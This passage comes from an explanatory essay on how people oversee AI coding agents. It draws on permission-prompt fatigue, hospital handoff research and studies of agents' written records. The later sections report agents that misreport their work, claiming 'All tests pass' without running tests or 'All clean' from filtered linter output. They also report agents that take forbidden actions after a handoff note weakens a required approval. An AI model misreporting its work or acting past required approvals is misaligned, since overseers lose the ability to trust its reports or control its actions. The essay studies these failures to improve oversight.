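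Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, objected that many of these misses are just hasty key presses. Most of the effect went away when people could correct a response. Approving an agent's command is usually harder to correct, because the command starts at once. Giving the developer a few seconds to take back her approval might therefore catch some slips. Making her wait before she can answer seems less promising, since a forced delay did not eliminate the effect in one of the experiments that Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

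The rarity of bad requests may not fully explain Anthropic's result, even though people refused many bad requests in an experiment where they were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds decided whether to approve each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task called for, and people refused about 60% of those. But the prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants had no other work to do, which may also have helped them spot overreach. The study also counted as overreach some actions that many people would welcome. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

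For another group in the same study, a model allowed eight of the actions and sent the other ten to 44 participants, so seven of every ten prompts they saw were overreach. They refused 54% of the overreach, but should have refused more if more frequent faults always made people more alert. Rarity may matter mainly when faults are very rare, as in mammography, and hardly at all when they make up between 39% and 70% of prompts.

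### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms predict that people will catch fewer dangerous commands after 50 safe ones. By then a tester has seen the same box 50 times, has worked for longer and has learned that prompts are nearly always harmless. A better experiment would assign people at random to conditions that change one of these at a time. Roughly, the mechanisms predict:

| Change to the experiment | Habituation | Declining vigilance | Low prevalence |
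|---|---|---|---|
| A rest, with the same number of prompts | Some recovery | Clear recovery | Little change |
| A new appearance for each prompt | Clear recovery | Little change | Little change |
| More dangerous commands among the same number of prompts | Little change | Little change | Clear improvement |

The columns may overlap. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. On a quarter of the searches, they then asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In displays that contained a T, people's minds wandered more when Ts were rare, and people missed more Ts when their minds wandered. In several analyses, rarity explained almost nothing beyond what mind wandering explained. Dewis and colleagues don't claim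 that mind wandering accounts for the whole effect, because that would be hard to reconcile with two decades of other research. If they are right, people miss rare faults partly because they get bored, and adding dangerous commands would help partly by keeping them alert.

Planting such commands could also be useful outside the laboratory. Airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags and tells the screener afterward. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters. Adding displays with a planted target, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the other targets without more false alarms. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. An agent product that occasionally showed a fake request to delete a database might therefore help people notice deletions, but not a command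 that publishes customer records. The fake requests would at least let the company continuously measure how often users catch them, though users might dislike the extra prompts.

### How many dangerous actions get through

The number of dangerous actions that a person approves depends on how many prompts she answers, how many of them are dangerous and how many of those she catches:

dangerous actions approved = prompts × share that are dangerous × (1 − catch rate)

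Suppose the developer answers 100 prompts a day for 220 working days, or 22,000 a year. Anthropic writes of "dozens or hundreds" of such decisions a day, so 100 is plausible. There seems to be no published figure for the share that are dangerous. Assume it is one in 1,000. She then meets 22 dangerous commands a year, and at the testers' catch rate of 13.6% she approves 19 of them. The result changes with the assumption:

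| Assumed share of prompts that are dangerous | Dangerous prompts a year | Approved at a 17% catch rate | Approved at 13.6% | Approved at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 220 | 183 | 190 | 209 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% adds only about three approved dangerous actions a year in the middle row. The testers were already missing most dangerous commands early in the session, so shortening sessions would help little unless the early catch rate also improved. The assumed share of dangerous prompts affects the yearly total far more. Many of these approvals would cause no lasting damage, because the developer has backups or the agent is working on a copy.

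Reading every prompt properly would also take time. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action took about eight seconds for each. At that pace, the developer would read for more than two hours for every dangerous command she met, assuming again that one in 1,000 is dangerous. That time is worth taking if the command would wipe the live database, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. Someone who clicks through may have sensibly judged that most of her prompts are harmless, but the same box appears for the harmful ones.

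Reducing the number of prompts does not automatically make people more careful. A third group in Yan's study first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, yet this group approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. The comparison is not quite fair, because this group saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of them later. One possible reason for the higher approval rate is that people who have just written rules feel protected by them.

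Giving people something specific to check may do more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data without a close look. These developers may be more careful people, but the survey found no such difference for those who described themselves as careful reviewers in general. For the developer in the corridor, the equivalent would be a prompt that shows which database the command would affect, whether it is the live one and what would change.

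## What hospital handoffs show about passing on context

The developer in the corridor had to judge a command without knowing its context. Hospital doctors pass on context every day, when a new shift takes over patients it hardly knows. Medical researchers have measured on real wards whether better handoffs reduce mistakes.

### The five parts of a shift handoff

In a shift handoff, the outgoing doctor tells the incoming one about the patients and passes on responsibility for them. They rarely have time to discuss everyone. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes a Vancouver hospital where one doctor covers 100 to 110 patients overnight, so the day teams have to choose which ones to mention.

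I-PASS is a mnemonic for what a handoff should contain: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. A contingency plan is an if-then instruction, such as what to do if the patient develops a fever. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor summarizes the case aloud so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

The same five parts could structure the agent's return of the refund code:

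| Part | On a ward | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable or needs watching | The code pays out the shop's money, so it needs a careful check |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital and what has happened since | The agent added a refund function and a column in the test database, and all tests pass |
| Action list | What the incoming doctor has to do tonight | Add the column to the live database, then release the code |
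| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | Refunds use the list price; if an order had a discount, check the amount |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The incoming doctor summarizes the case | The developer states what she thinks a customer will get back, and the agent corrects her |

The summary the developer received covered little more than the second row. The fourth row would have prevented her mistake, but only if the agent had recognized that the list price was an assumption. An agent that took the list price for granted would leave the row empty or warn her about something else. The fifth row is more promising because it starts from what the developer believes.

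### Fewer errors at nine hospitals

The best-known test of I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Amy Starmer and colleagues. They introduced it to resident doctors, who are still training in their specialty, on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted errors again for six months at the same time of year. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013.

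The program included much more than a mnemonic. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and could also work through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback. The hospitals added the mnemonic's five parts to their written handoff forms and ran a publicity campaign with a logo and posters.

To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital went through the patients' records and orders five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors who did not know which period an incident came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient. Before they discussed their differences, they agreed about 70% of the time. The results cover 10,740 admissions:

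| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Preventable adverse events (errors that caused harm) per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |
| Near misses and harmless errors per 100 admissions | 19.7 | 15.5 | 21% fewer |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | No reliable change |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 | No reliable change |

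Residents passed on more of the important information without taking longer, and they spent as much time with patients as before.

The improvement varied by type of error. Errors in diagnosis fell by more than a third, but medication errors, which made up nearly half of all errors at the start, did not reliably fall. That is plausible, since a doctor can miscalculate a dose hours after a perfect handoff. Errors in taking a patient's history or doing a physical examination fell from 43 to zero across the nine hospitals. That drop seems too large to come from better handoffs alone, and may partly reflect a change in how people recorded or classified these errors.

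The results also varied by hospital, with error rates falling reliably at six of the nine. At one of those six, the rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. At one of the other three, it rose from 22.1 to 26.0, which could be chance. Much of the overall fall came from the two hospitals with the highest starting rates. Without them, the published counts give a fall from 17.3 to 15.1, or about 13%. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, so passing on more information does not seem to have been enough to reduce errors everywhere.

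A before-and-after study has no comparison group working the old way at the same time. If a hospital also hired better staff or installed new software that year, the effect of that change can't be separated from the effect of I-PASS. The hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. The steady rate of non-preventable events suggests that the patients had not become healthier or the nurses less thorough. But a general enthusiasm for safety would produce the same pattern, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether their hospital had adopted I-PASS. Starmer and colleagues think I-PASS is the most likely cause but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it.

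The study also cannot show which part of the programme worked. The benefit may have come from the workshop, or from having a senior doctor listen in and comment. A company that puts five headings in its agent's summaries has copied only the easiest part, and may have left out the part that helped.

### More complete handoffs with no clear fall in harm

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. At the start, 20% of the spoken handoffs they observed usually or always contained all five parts, and by the end 66% did. Residents reported 47% fewer harmful events caused by poor handoffs.

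That figure is larger than the one from the nine hospitals, but the evidence behind it is weaker. The residents counted the events from memory during a campaign that promoted I-PASS to them, and they returned only 59% of the surveys. Several of the researchers also hold equity in a company that teaches I-PASS, but they designed the study before the company was conceived, and statisticians with no involvement in the company did the analysis.

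Studies with a comparison group have been less encouraging. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, tested a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new method at different, randomly chosen times, so for a while some use the old method while others use the new one. Staff included more of the required information in their handoffs under the new method, but the rate of preventable adverse events was the same under both, at 60.4 per 1,000 days of hospital stay.

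The uncertainty around that result runs from 26% fewer events to 34% more, which narrowly excludes the 30% fall seen at the nine hospitals but not a smaller one. The trial also took place in intensive care, which the nine-hospital study had left out. Staff there watch patients so closely that they may soon discover whatever a handoff omits, though the trial did not test this.

In Vancouver, Tam and colleagues randomly chose nine of 18 ward teams to be trained in a similar mnemonic and given a fixed time and a quiet place for handoffs. The trained teams told the night doctor about more patients (63 per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 47). Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients handed over by trained teams and 4.1% of those handed over by the others. There were only 20 errors in total, so training could have halved the error rate or more than doubled it. The reviewers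 checked only patients who had been handed over, so they would have missed errors that happened because nobody had mentioned the patient. Tam and colleagues counted deaths and overnight transfers to intensive care among all the teams' patients, and found no reliable difference in those either.

Surgeons at two large trauma centres made lasting improvements to written handoffs. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months. Among nearly 2,000 patients, however, they found no reliable change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. Handoffs are only one of many influences on these outcomes, and the researchers say they may have had too few patients to detect a difference.

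They also mention that they could tell whether a handoff contained each element but not whether the information was accurate, a limitation of most of this research. If the agent had written "customers get back what they paid" in its summary, it would have earned full marks for that element even though the statement was false. Training clearly gets people to pass on more, but it is much less certain how often this prevents an error.

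### The cost of writing and reading handoffs

Doctors may also abandon a good form. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, describe a written tool that experienced hospital doctors in Atlanta used about 45% of the time during a trial and then dropped. In interviews, the doctors complained that they had to fill it in for every patient, including stable ones, and suspected that the night staff didn't read it. They sent chat messages about patients who really worried them. One doctor had tried handing over almost everyone and found that it "gets really overwhelming".

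A language model could write the notes, filling in all five headings for every patient or coding task in seconds. Someone would still have to read them, and a complete note would tell the reader less than one written by a doctor. A doctor who writes a contingency plan has probably thought about what might go wrong with that patient, whereas a model can produce a plausible plan for any patient because the form has a space for one. A good test of AI-written handoff notes would therefore compare them with the patient's true condition and count the errors that followed, since checking that every heading is filled in would show almost nothing.

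### When anaesthetists change during an operation

These programmes are all meant to improve handoffs that will happen anyway. In surgery, researchers can study whether a handoff itself does harm, because some anaesthetists stay until the end of an operation and others hand over to a colleague partway through.

Most studies suggest that patients do worse when their anaesthetist changes during surgery. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 14 studies covering more than a million patients. The risk of death or serious complications in hospital was 44% higher for patients whose anaesthetist had changed. But 13 of the 14 studies used existing records, and the results varied widely.

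One of the largest studies, by Jones and colleagues (2018), covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. In 5,941 cases, the anaesthetist handed the case over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, other illnesses, and the type and length of the operation, the gap shrank to 6.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 9.1.

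The only randomized trial in the review found no harm. In *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022), Meersch and colleagues describe the HandiCAP trial, which assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres to have a handover or not. They counted deaths, readmissions and serious complications within 30 days:

| | Handover | No handover |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 30% | 33% |
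| Death | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Readmission | 13% | 16% |
| Serious complication | 22% | 22% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. For the combined outcome, the confidence interval runs from 6.8 points in favour of handovers to 1.9 points against them. This interval doesn't overlap with the one from Ontario, so chance is unlikely to explain the conflict between the two results.

Both studies can still be right, because Jones and colleagues measured what tends to accompany a handover, while Meersch and colleagues measured what a handover causes. In Ontario, operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the rest, and were more often urgent. If a patient bleeds unexpectedly, the operation may run past the end of the anaesthetist's shift. That patient then has both a handover and a complication, although the handover didn't cause the complication.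 Adjusting for the length of the operation helps only partly, because it can't separate long operations that surgeons expected to be long from those that ran over because something went wrong.

The handovers may also have differed. In Germany they were assigned at random, so the anaesthetists presumably had time to prepare. The Ontario records include handovers by people who were ill, exhausted or needed elsewhere, and a hurried handover could be dangerous even if a calm one is not. None of the German centres used a standard protocol, so good checklists can't explain the German result.

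Researchers who study AI agents through usage logs will face the same problem as the Ontario researchers. People probably walk away from long tasks more often than short ones, and long tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. A company might therefore find more faulty code in sessions where the user left, even if leaving had no effect on how well people reviewed the code. To measure the effect of leaving, researchers would have to randomly assign users to leave or stay.

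### What a newcomer may notice

A trial may also find no overall effect because two opposite effects cancel out. The incoming anaesthetist knows less about the operation so far, but is probably less tired and may question something the outgoing anaesthetist had stopped noticing. In 1982, Cooper and colleagues reported on relief anaesthetists who discovered errors when they took over. *Anesthesiology Handoff Simulation Case*, a training exercise, also mentions that a few studies found possible benefits from handoffs, although it treats them mainly as a time of risk. Reports of such discoveries show that a newcomer can catch an error, but not how often this happens, because nobody reports the errors that both people missed.

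A later study by Terekhov and colleagues, included in Zou and colleagues' review, examined 140,754 operations at a single American centre. Permanent handovers had no reliable link with complications. But when a colleague relieved the anaesthetist for a break, the odds of death or a major complication were about 7% lower than when there was no break (interval 2% to 11%).

An anaesthetist's break is the closest match to delegation in the hospital research, because the person who leaves comes back to the same job. The benefit could come from the rest, from the colleague's fresh look at the patient, or from the first anaesthetist's own fresh look on returning. But the breaks may not help at all. Anaesthetists are more likely to take one when the patient is doing well, which could fully explain an effect this small.

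Still, it raises the possibility that the developer's absence helps her in one respect. If she had watched the agent work for forty-five minutes, she might have seen the list price so often that it looked normal. She comes back from the meeting without that familiarity. Research on being out of the loop is mostly about what people lose by not following a process, and less about what they might gain.

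But an incoming anaesthetist can look at the patient and the monitors, which give evidence that didn't come from the outgoing colleague. Almost everything the developer has to review, including the tests, came from the agent. Her fresh look is worth more if she examines something the agent did not produce, such as a few of last week's real orders that used a discount code.

### Questions in both directions

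Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, studied how doctors use the chance to interrupt and ask questions when they receive a handoff in person. Thirty doctors at a Geneva hospital, only two of whom had training in handoffs, took part in a simulated night shift. Each received information about four patients, took calls from a nurse, and then had to leave early and hand over six patients to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed beforehand on what each of these handoffs should contain.

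On average, the participants passed on 52% of what the senior doctors had listed as essential, and nearly two thirds of what they said was not on the list. More experienced doctors did no better. Huber and colleagues point out that the list is open to dispute, because experts often disagree about what is essential. More than half of the handoffs did not mention what might go wrong, but for three of the eight cases the senior doctors had not listed anything of that kind either.

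As receivers, all thirty participants asked questions, but only one summarized what he or she had heard, and only for one patient. Doctors apparently ask questions without being taught to, but need training to give the receiver's summary, the last part of I-PASS.

A question helps only if the person asking it suspects that something is missing, while a summary can also expose a misunderstanding that neither side suspected. The outgoing doctor often can't notice such a misunderstanding without a prompt. Huber and colleagues cite a study in which the most important fact about a patient did not get across in 60% of cases, even though the doctor passing it on was convinced that the colleague had understood.

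The developer can also question her agent, in some ways more easily than a night doctor can question a colleague who wants to go home. The agent is still available hours later, and she can ask it about any line of code. The hospital doctors in Atlanta valued chat messages for this "closed loop", in which the other person could reply.

The comparison is weaker for the answers. A doctor who has looked after a patient all day remembers why he changed a drug. If the software has cleared or condensed the agent's earlier reasoning, the agent may have to infer a reason from the code, and the developer can't easily tell that reason from the original one. Two doctors also share years of training, so the one leaving can often tell from a strange question that the other has misunderstood the case. And while a doctor arriving for the night takes over someone else's plan, the developer is taking back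 her own task, so she may assume she already knows what it involves.

The synthesis also needs a change before it can catch the refund error. On a ward, the incoming doctor repeats what the outgoing one has said to check whether the message arrived. If the developer repeats the agent's summary, that the shop can now issue refunds and every test passes, the agent will correctly confirm it and she will learn nothing. She has to add something from her own knowledge of the shop, for example that a customer who paid $80 for a $100 item will get $80 back. The agent might agree with that too, so it is safer to have it run that order through the refund function and show her the amount.

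## What an agent's written record keeps and loses

A developer who comes back to finished work usually starts by reading what the agent wrote, though she can also question the agent or try an order herself. In the refund example, she had a short summary, a list of changed files and a report that every test passed. What the agent included and left out determines whether these could have led her to the list price.

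### From a full log to a few sentences

While an agent works, the software around it logs each command, edit and result. This log is the best evidence of what happened because the agent doesn't write it, but few people will read it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared logs with final reports in the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions in its session.

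A report is meant to be shorter than the log, so it has to leave some things out. But the amount left out was a poor indicator of bad work. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

A shorter record can lose several kinds of information. Suppose the developer had also told her agent to leave the live database alone, and that the agent first tried to look up the amount each customer paid, got an error and fell back on the list price:

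| | In the full log | In a prose summary | In structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint: leave the live database alone | Her own message, near the top | Easily left out, since the agent did nothing about it | Kept if there is a heading for constraints |
| Assumption: refunds equal the list price | A line of code with no comment | "Calculates the refund amount" | Kept only if the agent recognizes it as an assumption |
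| Failed attempt: looking up the amount paid | An error message among dozens of results | "Refunds now work" | Kept if there is a heading for failures |

The agent may also depend on a shortened record, since compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. In most popular agents, the language model writes this summary itself, following a fixed instruction, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make it less accurate. Some products ask the model afterward whether the summary left out anything critical, or keep the original log so that someone can replay the session, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

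The instruction for the summary also matters. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) contrasts a general prompt from Anthropic, which asks for information such as the current state and next steps, with one from the coding agent Pi, which requires seven sections and has a heading for constraints and preferences.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured what such summaries lose. A language model picked out 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 real coding sessions, and a judge model checked whether each one survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% of them (24.5% according to a second judge). They dropped more than a third of the instructions about how to work and more than a third of those about what to leave alone. "Leave the live database alone" is of the second kind. The developer remembers saying it and has no reason to suspect the agent has lost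 it.

### What a reader can learn from the agent's report

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much of a task a reader can reconstruct from an agent's written record. They used language models as readers, and most of the other experiments on these records also use AI systems in place of people. These experiments measure what information is available after a handoff, which limits what a person could learn from the record. They don't show what a person would notice, because a model reads every line it receives and a developer returning from a meeting may not.

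An agent worked on 37 software bugs in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model wrote questions about what had happened, such as which test had failed. The same model then answered them, working from one record at a time, and a separate grading step scored the answers:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
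| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked directly | 93.6% |

In one case, the agent found that its change to Django, a framework for building websites, could cause a server error for certain users who changed their password and then visited from another device. The agent's reports didn't explain this, so a developer who relied on them wouldn't have known to ask about it. This omission makes the agent's own score of 93.6% less reassuring.

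Two people checked a sample of the missing information and judged that in more than half the cases, the report mentioned the event but gave too little detail to answer the question. Adding another bare mention didn't help, but adding the evidence raised scores by about 19 points. Rewritten reports of about the same length scored eight points higher than the originals, so length wasn't the main obstacle.

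The model that wrote and answered the questions also did much of the grading, and it may have favoured details that a supervisor doesn't need, such as exact file names. In one of several checks by Xu and colleagues, the reports still scored only 55% on questions that two models both marked as relevant to supervision, compared with 91% for the full record.

A report can also claim more than the agent established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code. The agent filtered the output down to one line and then reported "All clean." This line showed that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but not whether it had found problems. The paper recommends putting such evidence next to the claim and listing unfinished checks separately, though nobody has tested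 whether this changes readers' decisions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a blunter case, in which a report stated "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. They can't say how common this is, because their automated check of such claims agreed poorly with their own reading. Such false reports may be unusual. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small jobs with a tempting shortcut, and most of them never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. The refund summary misled the developer without making a false claim, since all the tests did pass.

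### What a second agent has to rediscover

A successor has to do more work when information is missing, even if it eventually finishes the job. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent during 75 tasks, at points such as its first edit or first test result, which produced 181 unfinished jobs. A second agent then took over from the same files, and only the record of the earlier work varied.

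One group of successors got no record. Others got the raw log, a prose summary, or structured notes. Software filled in some fields of the notes directly from the log, such as the changed files and the latest test result, and a model wrote the rest, including failures, remaining uncertainty and what might need undoing. Three models served as successors, for 2,172 runs in all. The "steps" below are the median number of actions and results before the successor finished:

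| Record | Length of first prompt (characters) | Steps: Qwen | Steps: Gemma | Steps: Devstral | Solved: Qwen | Solved: Gemma | Solved: Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | 99 | 49 | 175 | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| Raw log | 87,000 | 41 | 21 | 73 | 52% | 49% | 49% |
| Prose summary | 9,800 | 53 | 33 | 123 | 51% | 44% | 44% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55 | 39 | 125 | 51% | 44% | 45% |

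Every type of record greatly reduced how much the successors had to rediscover. The raw log reduced it the most and was the only record that reliably raised the share of solved tasks for all three successors. The notes did so only for Devstral. A person probably couldn't use the raw log as effectively as the successors did, since its 87,000 characters would take about an hour to read.

Structured notes did no better overall than a free summary of the same length. In one task, only the successor with structured notes found a solution, because the notes included the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about a partial fix. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the earlier agent had tested its work, and the successor using them failed, while those with a summary or the raw log succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw notes that described the earlier work correctly but left out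 a warning or the exact test command, and successors that trusted the earlier agent's interpretation and pursued an approach that didn't work.

In 61 of the 181 jobs, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to leave the fix intact. Devstral did so 77% of the time without a record and at least 93% of the time with one. A person who doesn't know why a strange-looking line is there may likewise mistake it for an error and change it.

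Every successor in this experiment also received the original task description and lacked only the history of the work, so the results show little about what happens when a requirement is lost.

### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied that loss. In one of their invented office tasks, someone wants to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first. One agent reads the policy and correctly reports that the approval is missing. A second step rewrites this report as a handoff note that calls the approval "a formality". A third agent reads the note, acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

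A summary can thus mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. Under the proposed scheme, a note should preserve this by stating that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what to do in the meantime.

They ran 1,296 such episodes with six model set-ups. The first agent had identified the requirement in all of them, so any loss came later:

| Treatment of the requirement in the handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
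|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Several rounds of summary | 97% | 32% |
| Summary in a format meant to preserve it | 28% | 0% |
| Plan or deadline placed before it | 65% | 29% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76% | 33% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 77% | 61% |

These rates don't measure how often agents lose requirements in ordinary use. The researchers created the pressures in the table, and they told the third agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone. An agent that could open the policy might have caught the problem. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while one version of DeepSeek did so in 58% of episodes.

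In the repair experiment, the researchers restored all four pieces of information in 64 handoff notes, nearly all of which were damaged, and forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also brought them to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73%. Recording that the approval was missing therefore did little good unless the note also made clear that the next agent must not proceed.

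Forbidden actions by the third agent also fell sharply, to 1.6%, when the researchers left the notes alone and told it to check for authorization. But the notes were as bad as before, and the next reader might not make that check. A returning developer therefore can't take a safe outcome so far as proof that the record is sound. For example, if the agent had found that the live database needed a backup before any change, a note saying "a backup is recommended" would leave out that the backup was required.

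### When one agent switches between unfinished tasks

An agent can lose track of a task even without a handoff. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents 200 tasks, each given as a series of requests. In one version, the requests came one after another. In the other, the agent also worked on four unfinished tasks from the same software project between requests. Each task had its own copy of the files, so changes for one task couldn't affect another's files, but all the tasks shared one conversation.

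On average, agents solved 45.7% of tasks without switching and 34.2% with switching, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. The gap ranged from 6 to 15 points across the seven agents. It was larger when the other tasks involved a different part of the project (14.9 points) than a nearby part (8.1 points), although the two groups contained different tasks.

In one case, an agent had to correct how a program handled a fixed default value and later extend the rule to defaults that the program calculates. After switching tasks, it added the extension but left the original rule unfinished, apparently because it believed that part was done. In another case, an agent returned to the right files and made the repair. When it had to submit the changes for that one task, it began collecting changes from all five and never produced a usable submission.

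Lost context may not explain the whole gap, because sessions with switching had many more requests to get through and runs that never finished counted as failures. But Chang and colleagues nearly closed the gap for the two models on which they tested a remedy. Their software selected the parts of the conversation that belonged to the current task and added a short record of that task's goal, constraints, progress and remaining work. One model's success rate with switching rose from 31.5% to 47%, about the same as without switching, and the other's rose from 43% to 48.5%.

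A developer who uses one long conversation for several jobs should therefore be wary of the agent's answers about the earlier jobs. Starting a separate conversation for each job would avoid the mixing, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Combining a person's report with the system's log

In Bishop, Stull and colleagues' *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), thirteen students wrote reports after playing a computer game set on a simple hospital floor. Each of five patients, in separate rooms, needed an item from a storeroom and then a message carried to or from another character. The students had ten minutes, with a two-minute memory game in the middle, and nobody could finish. They then had five minutes to write a report that would let another person, or their future selves, continue.

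Meanwhile, the game kept a log. The researchers designed it so that neither the log nor the student knew everything:

| | The log | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Movements between rooms, items fetched and delivered | Complete, with exact times | From memory |
| What patients and other characters said they needed | Missing | From memory |
| Plans, priorities and lessons learned | Missing | Available |

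To combine the students' free text with the log, the software first turned both into short factual statements, such as "Lily is in Room 1". It used a language model for the free text and fixed rules for the log. It then matched statements about the same person or object and marked each as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or in conflict. It removed outdated statements, so "Lily needs medicine" disappeared once the log showed a delivery. Finally, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) wrote a report from the remaining statements.

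Bishop and colleagues scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor and how far its false statements would set the successor back, in units based on the game's map and rules. The students' own reports saved a median of 159 units, and the combined reports saved 549. The setback from false statements was 136 units for the students' own reports and 46 for the combined reports. Combined reports also saved more than reports from the log alone.

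But the log alone produced almost no false information. Adding the students' memories introduced most of the errors in the combined reports, because some students had misremembered a name, a place or a detail of a task that the log couldn't check. When the researchers weighted false information three times as heavily as missing information, reports from the log alone scored higher than the combined ones. They chose that weight by hand, so the ranking is tentative.

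Careful matching may be unnecessary with better models. When GPT-4.1 mini summarized the log and the student's report together in one step, the false information caused a loss of 180 units, four times the loss with matching. GPT-5.6 Terra did at least as well in one step as it did with matching. The researchers argue that matching still has an advantage because someone can inspect where each statement came from. But their finished reports didn't show these sources, so a reader couldn't tell a confirmed fact from a student's guess.

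When scoring the students' reports, the software also discarded most of the advice and lessons in them, such as to focus on one patient at a time. These made up 35% of the clauses on average, and no log contains them.

Nobody continued the game from any of the reports, so the savings were calculated for an imaginary successor. The students were also handing work over, whereas the developer is taking it back from an agent. Still, knowledge is divided in a similar way, since the agent's log shows what it did but only the developer knows what she meant. If she had used the two minutes before her meeting to write "customers get back what they paid", software could have compared that sentence with the agent's work and marked a conflict. To do so, it would first have had to turn the code into a comparable statement, such as "an $80 order leads to a $100 refund". The game's software had a much easier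 task, because it only had to apply the rule that a patient can't be in two rooms at once.

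## How people check what a browsing agent did

Most of the experiments on agents' written records used language models as readers, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested people. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows its user a trace of each run.

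Anyone can check a browsing agent's answer by opening the same website. But the answer is often just a name or a number, and no test will fail if it is wrong.

### A guessed ticket price

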